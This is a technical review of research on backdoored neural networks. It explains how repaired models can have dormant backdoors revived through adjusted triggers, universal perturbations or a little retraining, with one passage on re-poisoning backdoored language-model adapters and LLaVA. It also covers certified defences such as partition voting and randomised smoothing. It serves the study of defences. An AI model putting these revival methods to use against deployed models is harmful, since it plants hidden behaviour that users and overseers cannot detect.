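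The plotted white-box ASR rose only from about 92% to 100%, so even 100 samples gave a high ASR. Limiting the attacker to a small set of images would therefore offer little protection if the weights are public. However, the blended trigger is one of the easiest to revive, with a white-box ASR above 98% for every defence in the main experiment. More samples might help more with triggers that are harder to revive.

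The attacker uses these samples to optimise the attack, not to poison the training data, so the flat line for query-based attacks doesn't show how many poisoned samples an attacker needs for a backdoor to survive a repair.

### The same attack on clean models

A small, carefully chosen change can mislead an ordinary image classifier too. To find out how much of their success came from the backdoors, Zhu and colleagues ran their attacks on clean models with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05:

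| Network and dataset | White-box, clean model | White-box, repaired models | Query-based, clean model | Query-based, repaired models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of the query-based attack's success could have come from ordinary adversarial vulnerability, because the attack did only three points better on repaired models than on clean ones. Excluding the four models that NC failed to repair lowers the average to 56.4% and removes the gap. Models repaired with NAD, SAU or FST were less vulnerable to this attack than a clean model.

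The gap is much wider on Tiny ImageNet, at 31 points for white-box attacks and 27 for query-based ones. One likely reason is that Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, while CIFAR-10 has only ten. Without a backdoor, pushing every image into one particular class is probably harder when there are many classes. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, and its clean model's white-box ASR lies between the other two ResNet-18 results.

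The white-box gap on CIFAR-10 may be small because the clean model's ASR was already 85%, rather than because backdoors matter less there. A repaired model's ASR could be at most 15 points higher, and it was nine points higher. On Tiny ImageNet, the gap was 31 points out of a possible 60. In both cases, the gap was a little more than half of the maximum possible. By contrast, the query-based gap on CIFAR-10 was only three points out of a possible 43.

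Large norm bounds make it useless to compare attacks on repaired models with attacks on models that never had a backdoor. When the attacker can change an image enough, the perturbation overwhelms the picture and the ASR approaches 100% on any model. Zhu and colleagues' finding that every defence fails at large bounds is therefore weak evidence about what those defences left of the backdoor. Very small bounds are also uninformative if the attack fails on both kinds of model.

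A better measure might be the smallest bound at which the attack works. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) found that universal perturbations can be smaller on backdoored models than on clean ones, because they tend to exploit the backdoor's shortcut to the target class. Xu and colleagues used this difference to detect backdoors in tests on 240 models. If a repair leaves the shortcut partly intact, the smallest bound for the repaired model should fall between those for the backdoored and clean models. Zhu and colleagues' comparison used a single bound, so it can't show how much smaller a perturbation can be on a repaired model.

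In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) computed a different perturbation for each image, with an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255 (about 0.063). Their first version had the same problem of also succeeding on clean models. They suspected that it worked like an ordinary adversarial attack, so they added a penalty for perturbations that also fool a model from which they had removed the backdoor using the real trigger. With this penalty, the attack still worked on repaired models, which is better evidence of leftover backdoors than a high ASR alone.

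### Measuring what remains of the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues also looked for traces of the backdoor inside the repaired models. Their backdoor existence coefficient, or BEC, uses the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model. In each layer, they compared how these neurons and the corresponding ones in another model respond to triggered images. The coefficient is

BEC = average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean),

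where S_repaired is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models, and S_clean is the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. Identical responses have a similarity of 1. The BEC is therefore 1 for the backdoored model itself and 0 for the clean model. If S_repaired were 0.8 and S_clean 0.3 in every layer, it would be 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

The BEC remained high across the defences even when the original trigger almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors were dormant rather than gone. For most attacks, the BEC was also strongly correlated with the white-box ASR of the adjusted trigger. However, each correlation was based on only six defences, and there were exceptions such as FT-SAM, which had one of the lower BECs but an average white-box ASR of 96%.

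A high BEC doesn't prove that the backdoor still works either. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so many of its neurons will respond similarly whether or not the backdoor survives. A clean model trained separately doesn't start from those weights. A fairer baseline would be a model that did start from them but had certainly lost the backdoor, such as the one Min and colleagues used for their penalty.

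In their NeurIPS presentation, Zhu and colleagues compared their adjusted trigger with a general universal perturbation that doesn't start from the original trigger. The adjusted trigger activated the model in much the same way as the original, while the general perturbation worked quite differently. Starting from the original trigger also made the search easier and faster.

These results suggest that the attack uses what remains of the backdoor. But the model could respond similarly to the original and adjusted triggers just because they look almost the same. The faster search is harder to explain without a surviving backdoor, unless the original trigger also pushes a clean model towards the target class.

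### Adding noise to every query

A defender can try to disrupt a query-based search by adding random noise to every input the model receives. The attacker then gets less reliable feedback about each candidate perturbation. Zhu and colleagues tested this against the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 with four of the defences. The averages are:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 82% |
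| 0.01 | 91% | 81% |
| 0.02 | 88% | 81% |
| 0.03 | 83% | 76% |
| 0.04 | 76% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 68% | 65% |

The highest noise level lowered clean accuracy by 23 percentage points and the ASR by only 17. Low noise levels kept accuracy fairly high but barely affected the attack. For one defence, SAU, the ASR rose from 73% to 84% at a noise level of 0.02, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

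Zhu and colleagues list noise as a limitation of their attack, but few developers would accept losing so much accuracy for so little protection. The original and adjusted triggers also withstood random noise better than the general universal perturbation did, which may explain why the defence performed poorly.

### Teaching the backdoor again

Researchers have also tested repaired models by retraining them on a few poisoned samples. If traces of the backdoor remain, the model should relearn it faster than a clean model would learn it. Unlike optimisation samples, these samples change the model's weights. An attacker would need access to the model's training to do this, so the test is more useful for checking a repair than for simulating an attack by someone who can only change inputs.

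Min and colleagues retrained their image classifiers for five passes through 1,000 samples, most of them clean. They used less than 1% as many poisoned samples as the original attack. The average ASR rose again to about 85% in models repaired by FST and about 82% in those repaired by a pruning method. ASR stayed low in clean models retrained the same way. The difference between repaired and clean models was much clearer here than in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

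The same test also showed that a thorough repair is possible. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger, its ASR stayed low even after retraining. A defender rarely knows the trigger, so this method is mainly useful as a benchmark. Their findings held across several datasets and network designs, and for original attacks that poisoned 1% to 10% of the training data.

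Language models can relearn a backdoor just as quickly. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a defence reduced the ASR of backdoored LoRA adapters to 0%, but one pass of retraining on five poisoned examples returned it to 100%. The same training left the ASR at 0% for the original base model and a model with a clean adapter. A stronger version of the defence held the ASR to 49% after one pass, but it reached 100% after the second, a delay of only a few training steps.

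*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. After two pruning defences, 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high ASR. With OrthoPurify, a defence that removes certain directions from the model's weights, the ASR rose substantially more slowly as the number of poisoned samples increased from 10 to 500. The comparison didn't include a model that had never been backdoored, so it doesn't show how close OrthoPurify came to a complete repair.

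### Defences against re-activation

Zhu and colleagues expect their attack to perform poorly against a defence that lowers the BEC as well as the ASR. A defender can't aim for a low BEC directly, because calculating it requires a clean model for comparison and images with the real trigger. Newer defences therefore try to remove the backdoor more thoroughly by other means.

Min and colleagues found that ordinary repairs leave a model so close to its backdoored version that a little retraining can undo them. Their defence, Path-Aware Minimization, is designed to move the repaired model further from the backdoored one. It takes a model partway between the two, works out which weight changes would make that model safer, and applies them to the repaired model. This kept the ASR low after retraining in a range of settings.

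The method needs images with an approximate trigger, which the defender must reconstruct from the backdoored model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that this requirement makes the method weak against backdoors whose triggers are hard to reconstruct. They retrained models repaired by three leading defences, including SAU, and the ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted the retraining.

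Zhu, Wei and colleagues base their own defence on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill when they learn a new one. Forgetting is strongest when the two tasks are similar, so the defender should train on perturbations that resemble the backdoor trigger as closely as possible. The perturbations should also leave the main content of the image intact, to protect the model's ordinary accuracy. They report that the ASR stayed low under re-activation attacks, including query-based ones that computed a separate perturbation for each image.

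Results for newly proposed defences warrant some caution. In a 2025 review of how researchers test backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues re-tested several on harder datasets and against attacks designed to evade them, and found that the defences performed substantially worse than their published results suggested.

A low ASR can also overstate how well a repair works, because it counts only images that end up in the target class. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested SAU, FT-SAM and its own pruning method on traffic signs, with a separate perturbation for each image. SAU kept more images out of the target class than the pruning method, which was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM and held the ASR below 50% in half of the tests. But the share of perturbed images classified correctly was almost the same for all three defences, so the images that SAU kept out of the target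 class were often still misclassified.

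## Why are universal perturbations hard to find without access to the model?

A universal perturbation has to work on many images at once, and an attacker who can only query a model learns very little from each query. Small changes that fool a model on most images usually exist, and an attacker with the weights can find them from a modest number of samples. Without the weights, extra samples barely help because the main difficulty is the search. Attackers can often avoid that search by developing the perturbation on a similar model of their own.

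### One change for thousands of photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one small change can fool an ordinary image classifier, with no backdoor, on most photographs. They looked for a perturbation v that satisfies

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and Pr[ f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where f(x) is the class the network gives to image x and ξ is the norm bound. The number 1 − δ is the fooling rate they aimed for, meaning the share of images whose label changes. Any new label counts, so a fooling rate isn't directly comparable with a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR).

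Their method makes several passes through a set of images, one image at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, the method finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the perturbation and shrinks the result back to the norm bound. Finding that extra change requires the network's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

The perturbations had an ℓ∞ norm of at most 10 or an ℓ2 norm of at most 2,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Each bound is about 4% of the size of a typical ImageNet photograph in the same norm. Perturbations computed from 10,000 images fooled six standard networks on 78% to 94% of new images under the ℓ∞ bound and 82% to 90% under the ℓ2 bound.

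Perturbations built from fewer images fooled the network less often. On GoogLeNet, 500 images were enough to fool the network on more than 30% of new photographs, even though a set that small can't cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With 2,000 images the fooling rate was about 50%, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021). With 10,000 images it was 79% on new photographs and 81% on the images used to build the perturbation. Since these two rates are so close, more images would probably have added little.

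### Why a shared perturbation is harder

An attacker who can tailor the change to each image can always do at least as well as one who can't, because they could also use the same change on every image. If one photograph needs a brighter corner to change its label and another needs a darker one, a tailored attack can fool the network on both. An attacker using a universal perturbation has to find some other change that works on both photographs and thousands more.

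Universal perturbations exist because a network's weak spots are similar across images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that random perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 2,000 changed the label of 10% of images, compared with 85% for a universal perturbation of the same size. A random perturbation would have to be about ten times as large to fool the network on most images.

They then calculated the direction of the shortest path to a different label for many images. Most of these directions lay close to a small subspace made up of combinations of relatively few basic patterns. A random mixture of the 100 most important patterns fooled the network on 38% of new images. An attacker with gradients can measure the useful directions image by image, but one with only queries has to search for them in a space that, for a 224×224 colour picture, has about 150,000 dimensions.

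A backdoor attacker also needs the perturbation to produce a particular label. The universal perturbations in this study pushed most images into a few dominant labels, which were not chosen in advance. Forcing images into a class the attacker chooses is harder, although a leftover backdoor may make its target class one of the dominant ones.

### Too few samples or a poor search

A universal perturbation can perform badly for two reasons. The attacker may have too few samples and find a perturbation that fits them but fails on new images. Or the search may miss good perturbations even for the samples the attacker has.

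Let A(v) be the ASR of a perturbation v on all images and Â(v) its ASR on the optimisation samples. If v* is the best perturbation within the norm bound and v̂ is the one the attacker finds, the shortfall is

A(v*) − A(v̂) = [A(v*) − Â(v*)] + [Â(v*) − Â(v̂)] + [Â(v̂) − A(v̂)].

The first bracket averages to zero because v* doesn't depend on which samples the attacker has. The second measures the loss from poor search, and the third measures how much worse the perturbation does on new images than on the samples. More samples reduce the third bracket but not the second. If A(v*) is low, no perturbation within the bound works well, so neither more samples nor a better search can help.

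Experiments by Zhu and colleagues on repaired CIFAR-10 models suggest that the difficulty lies in the search. Their white-box and query-based attackers had the same ℓ∞ bound and number of samples, but the white-box attacker did far better on test images. Perturbations that worked on new images therefore existed within the bound and could be found with 1,000 samples, so the query-based attacker must have failed to find them.

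Zhu and colleagues could have tested this directly by also measuring the ASR on the optimisation samples, but they measured it only on test images. Their results when they varied the number of samples are consistent with this, since more samples raised the white-box ASR but left the query-based ASR about the same.

### What the queries cost

In the query-based attack, the search proposes a change to a randomly placed square of the perturbation. It keeps the proposal only if the total loss over all the optimisation samples falls. Checking one proposal therefore takes one query per sample. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 queries per image, so with 1,000 samples the search can use

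1,000 samples × 10,000 proposals = 10 million queries.

At 100 queries a second, that would take about 28 hours. The search can stop sooner if the ASR gets high enough.

With 100 samples, the same limit allows a million queries. An attacker with 1,000 samples can make ten times as many queries but test no more proposals. If a service capped the total at a million queries, having more samples could hurt, because an attacker with 1,000 samples could test only 1,000 proposals instead of 10,000.

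A simple model shows why the extra queries achieve so little. Suppose a proposal changes the loss on image i by c + eᵢ, where c is its general effect across images and eᵢ is specific to that image and averages zero. An attack on a single image can exploit both parts. Over m images, the average of the eᵢ is typically about 1/√m the size of a single eᵢ, which is a tenth for 100 images and a thirtieth for 1,000. Adding images makes the measurement of c more precise but doesn't make c larger, and 100 images may already give enough precision.

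This explanation is an inference from how the search works and goes beyond Zhu and colleagues' brief remark on the difficulty. *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018) earlier called a version of this problem "extremely difficult to approach directly", partly because an attacker can only estimate the loss by sampling images.

### Gradients and the number of dimensions

An attacker with the weights can calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values in one forward and backward pass. A query returns only the loss for one version of the image, so a query-based attacker has to change the image in some direction and query again to see how the loss changes.

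A random direction is a poor guide. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√d, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. A small step along it changes the loss by about 2% as much as a step of the same size along the gradient. If the attacker measures the slope in k random directions at right angles to each other and combines the results, the cosine rises to about

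√(k/d).

A gradient estimate needs 768 directions to reach 0.5. For a universal perturbation, the attacker has to measure each direction on all the samples. With 1,000 samples, one estimate takes about 769,000 queries, including one round to measure the starting loss. Ten million queries are enough for 13 such estimates, whereas a white-box attacker gets the exact gradient from 1,000 passes.

Optimisation theory gives a similar penalty. For convex problems, which have no false minima for a search to get stuck in, *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) compares methods that see gradients with methods that see two values of the function per step. To get within ε of the best value, they need about

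1/ε² steps with gradients and d/ε² steps without.

Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can avoid the extra factor of d on every such problem. This result supports the argument about dimension but doesn't prove it for Zhu and colleagues' attack, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex and their search doesn't estimate gradients.

Attackers can reduce the penalty if they know something about the gradient in advance. *Prior Convictions* (2018) proved that the standard way of estimating gradients from queries is, in a certain sense, optimal for an attacker with no such knowledge. It then used two regularities: similar inputs have similar gradients, and images have internal structure. Together they improved success rates and query efficiency by a factor of two to six, which is substantial but much smaller than a factor of 3,072.

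### Getting more from each query

Attackers can also search a much smaller space. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) optimised a small tile and repeated it across the image. The tile had 48 values for CIFAR-10, compared with 3,072 for a full image, and 27 or 192 for ImageNet, compared with about 150,000. A smaller tile makes the search easier but rules out many perturbations, including some of the best.

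They also used fresh images for every proposal. A defender might notice thousands of near-identical queries, so they queried each image only once or twice and then discarded it. The version with two queries adds a small change to an image, then subtracts it, and compares the losses. On a classifier of handwritten digits, with a generous ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, the share of new images that the classifier got wrong was:

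| Images queried | One query per image | Two queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 89% |
| 60,000 | 84% | 90% |

With 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 89% of images when it queried 500 images twice each and on 50% when it queried 1,000 images once each. A likely reason is that comparing two versions of the same image cancels out how hard that image is to misclassify, which otherwise adds noise to the result. The two attacks also used different search algorithms, so the second query per image may not explain the whole gap. In the right-hand column, using 120 times as many images added less than two points, so the number of samples was not the limit there.

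On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and 40,000 images, the attacks succeeded on 61% to 77% of images for four of the five networks tested. On the fifth, Inception v3, they succeeded on 22% with one query per image and 46% with two. So a query-based attacker can find universal perturbations with fairly few queries when any wrong label will do.

Searching for a perturbation that produces a chosen label took far more queries. Small tiles generally failed, and the two-query attack on ImageNet needed a tile with 3,072 values. On ResNet-50, that attack used 4 million queries to push between 44% and 52% of images into the chosen class, across three target classes. With one query per image, the attack used 40 million queries and reached 21% for the only class tested. Willmott and colleagues concede that this many queries would be impractical for a real attack. They report a 66% success rate for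 the two-query version in their abstract, but the highest rate in their results table is 52%.

An attacker needed fewer queries to choose the label when there were only ten classes. On CIFAR-10, Willmott and colleagues made two queries on each of at most 50,000 images and reached an average ASR of 52% across the ten targets. Zhu and colleagues' search reached 57% on a clean CIFAR-10 model, but it could use up to 100 times as many queries. The networks differed, and Willmott and colleagues allowed a slightly larger perturbation (0.063 instead of 0.05), but the comparison still suggests that checking every proposal against the same 1,000 images wastes most of the queries.

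Attackers can find universal perturbations without seeing the model's confidence scores. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) did so using only the predicted labels. Yu, Jeon and Hwang (2023), in *Decision-BADGE*, improved on this method by counting how many images in a batch the model still labels correctly. A single label is either right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether a tiny change helped, but the count over a batch changes in small steps. Decision-BADGE tries a random change in both directions and moves the perturbation in whichever direction causes more errors.

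On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this attack fooled the network on 86% of images, compared with 74% for the white-box method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The comparison favors the newer attack, because its perturbation was about a fifth larger in ℓ2 size and the white-box method was six years old. The newer attack made about 156,000 updates and queried a whole batch twice for each one. Even with batches of 32 images, that would be about 10 million queries.

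### Perturbations from other models

A transfer attack uses perturbations developed on another model, so it needs no search on the target. If those perturbations work on a target where a query-based search did badly, then good perturbations exist and the search failed to find them.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on their repaired CIFAR-10 models. An attacker who has a copy of the backdoored model can apply published defences to it and use the repaired copies as substitutes. They split the six defences into two groups of three, optimised a perturbation on the models from one group, and tested it on those from the other. These are the average ASRs for five of the defences:

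| Defence on the target model | Query-based attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| NC | 71.6% | 99.2% |
| NAD | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| i-BAU | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| SAU | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| FST | 55.3% | 70.3% |

The transfer attack had a higher ASR than the query-based attack on 27 of the 31 models that remained after excluding the four that NC failed to repair, averaging 85% against 52%. However, its ASR varied unpredictably between models. On a model backdoored with a blended trigger and repaired by FST, it reached only 24%, while the query-based attack reached 83%.

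The table omits FT-SAM because the preprint gives the same figures for it as for white-box attacks on i-BAU. These figures closely resemble the transfer results for SAU, including a very low ASR for the same backdoor, so they may well belong in the transfer column. Readers shouldn't rely on them, though, unless the published version clarifies where they belong.

The two attacks also worked under different conditions. The transfer attack had 5,000 optimisation samples, three substitute models and an ℓ2 bound of 1, while the query-based attack had 1,000 samples and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. Neither bound contains the other, so a transferred perturbation could lie outside the query-based attack's search space. The white-box results are better evidence that the search missed good perturbations, because they used the same bound as the query-based attack. The transfer results also show that an attacker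 can find good perturbations without the target's weights.

Zhu and colleagues used one bound for both white-box and transfer attacks on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, the average attack success rate (ASR) on a model repaired by ordinary fine-tuning was 92.1% in white-box attacks and 91.7% in transfer attacks. On a model repaired by CleanCLIP, a defence designed for such models, the figures were 80.5% and 70.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the transfer attacks worked so well because the two defences are similar.

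### How much the substitute has to resemble the target

Substitute models that start from the same backdoored weights as the target are unusually similar to it. An attacker who only added poisoned images to a dataset may never see the finished model, and would then have to train a less similar substitute.

Universal perturbations transfer between independently trained networks, but they become less effective. In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a perturbation developed on VGG-19 fooled that network on 78% of images and five others on 54% to 74%. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports results for an existing method, used to develop perturbations on AlexNet and VGG16 together. These perturbations fooled those two networks on 86% and 91% of images, the closely related VGG19 on 78%, and three less similar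 networks on 38% to 49%.

Even these tests may overstate what a real attacker could do. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually train the substitute and the target on the same dataset with the same classes, which a real attacker may not know. They collected about 2 million images from the web and trained substitutes on a subset, with no data in common with the targets. Attacks using four such substitutes reduced the targets' accuracy by up to 61%, compared with up to 72% when substitutes and targets shared both data and classes. An attack using a single substitute trained on only two classes reduced it by 21%.

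Jalwana and colleagues also conclude that the attack is easier for those who can query the target. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' results, but Jalwana and colleagues used the queries differently. They used the target to label images close to the boundary between two classes, then trained the substitute on those labels so that it imitated the target better. This raised the attack's success rate by about five percentage points over transfer alone. Queries may therefore be more useful for improving a substitute than for searching directly for a perturbation.

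### Whether the problem is still hard

Recent work has made universal attacks easier mainly by improving transfer. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, describe a method that needs no images. It starts from random noise and optimises a perturbation on a substitute network. As the perturbation develops, patterns that are meaningful to the network appear in it, and the method crops regions of it to use in place of photographs. They report that the resulting perturbations transfer to other networks better than those of earlier data-free methods, and also outperform methods that use real images.

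Methods that need little or no data existed by 2018, when the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* described one that needed only a small number of images and another that needed none. Both relied on access to a network's internal features. If an attacker can calculate gradients on a suitable network, having few samples is a fairly weak limit.

Direct search on the target model has advanced less. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients, and notes that researchers have seldom tried such methods on universal attacks. The millions of queries that Willmott and colleagues needed are still a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants a model with many classes to output a particular label.

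The search may be easier on a repaired model because it can start from the original trigger, although Zhu and colleagues' search sometimes weakened the trigger. One possible cause is that their search adds an initial perturbation to the trigger and then accepts only improvements on that starting point, so a bad initial perturbation can undo some of the trigger's effect. A search might do much better with the same number of queries if it began with the unaltered trigger, used fresh images for each proposal and took its first directions from a substitute model.

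## Can a defender guarantee safety below a given budget?

A defender can guarantee that a small number of poisoned samples won't change a model's answer, but that number is often lower than attackers need. A 2020 method protects half of CIFAR-10's test images against nine added training images, while Turner and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 75. Guarantees against small triggers also exist, but when many samples carry the trigger, they hold only if it is very faint.

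Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. It holds for every attack within a stated budget, including ones not yet invented. Most defences have only been tested against known attacks, so a new attack can defeat them. Zhu and colleagues did this by adjusting the trigger. A certificate applies to one test input at a time, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly under any attack within the budget.

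### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage by letting each poisoned sample reach only one of many models. Their method, DPA for short, has three steps:

1. Divide the training set into k separate parts. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part using only the sample's own contents, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train one classifier on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of samples, so that the same data always give the same classifier.
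3. Let all k classifiers vote on each test input. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

Under the rule in step 1, adding or removing a sample changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If the defender instead dealt out the samples in order, one insertion could move all the later samples into different parts.

The proof assumes the worst, that a single poisoned sample gives the attacker full control of a classifier's vote. Suppose 250 classifiers vote on an image, with 180 votes for "bird", 50 for "dog" and 20 for other classes. The attacker's best move is to turn "bird" votes into "dog" votes, since each one narrows the gap by two. After 65 poisoned samples the score is 115 to 115. If "bird" has the lower class number, it wins the tie, so the prediction tolerates 65 poisoned samples. If "dog" has the lower number, it tolerates only 64. In general, the number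 is

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the defender uses whichever rival gives the smallest result.

The budget counts insertions and deletions. Altering an existing image counts as two changes because it removes the original and inserts a new version, which may land in a different part. In this example, the guarantee therefore covers an attacker who stamps and relabels up to 32 existing images, regardless of how much each image is changed.

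*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate covers backdoors only if the trigger fails when the training data are clean. The certificate guarantees that the vote on a triggered image stays what it would have been without poisoning, but that vote is already wrong if the trigger is large enough to fool clean models.

### More votes or better voters

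With k classifiers, no prediction can tolerate more than about k/2 poisoned samples. Raising k lifts this ceiling but leaves each classifier with less data. Levine and Feizi reported these results in 2020, where the last column gives the largest attack for which certified accuracy is still at least 50%:

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one classifier | Clean accuracy of the vote | Poisoned samples tolerated |
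|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Splitting CIFAR-10 into 250 parts leaves each classifier about 200 training images. The correct class gets about 88 of the 250 votes on average, so a vote of 180 to 50 is unusually decisive. MNIST's handwritten digits are much easier to learn. Even with 20 images each, the classifiers are right half the time, and their combined vote is right 93% of the time.

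An attacker who can only change labels is easier to guard against, because every classifier can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the classifiers. A version of DPA that does this tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 89%. This version offers no guarantee against a backdoor attacker, who also alters the images.

Later methods get larger guarantees from a similar vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which reuses each sample in several classifiers and uses the known overlap to count more precisely how many votes an attacker can change. Run-Off Election adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes.

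*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each classifier in an ensemble can withstand, instead of assuming that one poisoned sample controls a whole classifier. With robust classifiers, splitting the training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones. So far the method works only for label changes and very wide networks.

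### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

How far could better methods raise these numbers? Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit for every possible defence. If the most efficient learner needs n clean samples to classify an input correctly, then with a training set of N samples, no defence can tolerate more than about

N/n poisoned samples,

up to a constant factor. The attacker in the conjecture knows how the clean data are distributed and can both add and remove samples. Roughly speaking, if N/n samples are poisoned, any n samples drawn from the training set will contain about one poisoned sample on average. A learner that needs n samples can then no longer count on a clean set.

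In three simplified tasks, the attacker provably has to poison a smaller share of the data when the learner needs more samples. In the easiest task, the learner can already sort the inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's label. Labelling one group requires an example from it, which takes about k random samples to find, and the attacker only has to tamper with that group's samples, about 1/k of the data. In the second task, the learner has to memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs, so labelling one input takes about m samples and the attacker has to tamper with about 1/m of the data. In the third task, the classes are normally distributed. The closer together they are, the more samples the learner needs and the fewer the attacker has to poison.

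If the conjecture is true and DPA's classifiers learn efficiently, no defence can beat DPA by more than a constant factor. Suppose DPA splits 50,000 CIFAR-10 images into 50 parts of 1,000, and the winning class leads by 40% of the votes on a test image. That lead is 20 votes, so the prediction tolerates about 10 poisoned samples. Halving the number of images each classifier needs would allow twice as many parts and double that tolerance.

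Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by applying stronger random edits to the training images, which helps a classifier learn from fewer examples. The classifier then tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

The conjecture describes the best possible defence, and ordinary training is much weaker. It is therefore compatible with the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found, even though N/n grows with the dataset. A defender with ten times as much data for the same task can train ten times as many classifiers on parts of the same size, and so tolerate about ten times as many poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues put all their extra clean data into a single model, where it barely helped.

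Splitting works badly when data are scarce relative to what the task needs. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied data with linked items and an attacker who can change both labels and links. It was practical to split the data into only about ten parts, and the vote gave almost no certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

The limit may also be too pessimistic for a defender. It applies to one test input at a time, and the attacker may need different poisoned samples for each. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the effect of attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. A similar argument applies to backdoors, since the same poisoned samples have to work on many images. DPA's certified accuracy is conservative for the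 same reason, because it assumes the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned samples, up to the full budget, for every test image.

### Drowning the trigger in noise

A certificate can also cover triggers up to a given size. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adapted randomised smoothing, a method developed to protect trained models from small changes to their inputs. Unlike the defence that adds noise to queries, RAB adds noise during training. The defender makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh random noise to every image in each copy, trains a model on each copy, and lets the models vote.

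If the trigger is much fainter than the noise, the noisy training sets look statistically almost the same with and without it. The vote can then hardly change. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. If r training images carry the same trigger δ, the prediction is safe as long as

√r · ‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

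where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.

This inequality covers both of the attacker's budgets, the number of poisoned samples and the size of the trigger. With a hundredth as many poisoned samples, it allows a trigger ten times as large, the same trade-off as in Seddik and Seddik's budget curve for linear classifiers. The allowed sizes are small, though. With σ = 1, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the right-hand side is 1.28, so the certificate covers one poisoned image with a trigger of ℓ2 size up to 1.28, or 100 images with a trigger of up to 0.13. A 3×3 square that turns from black to white has a size of 5.2, so the certificate doesn't cover even one image with that patch.

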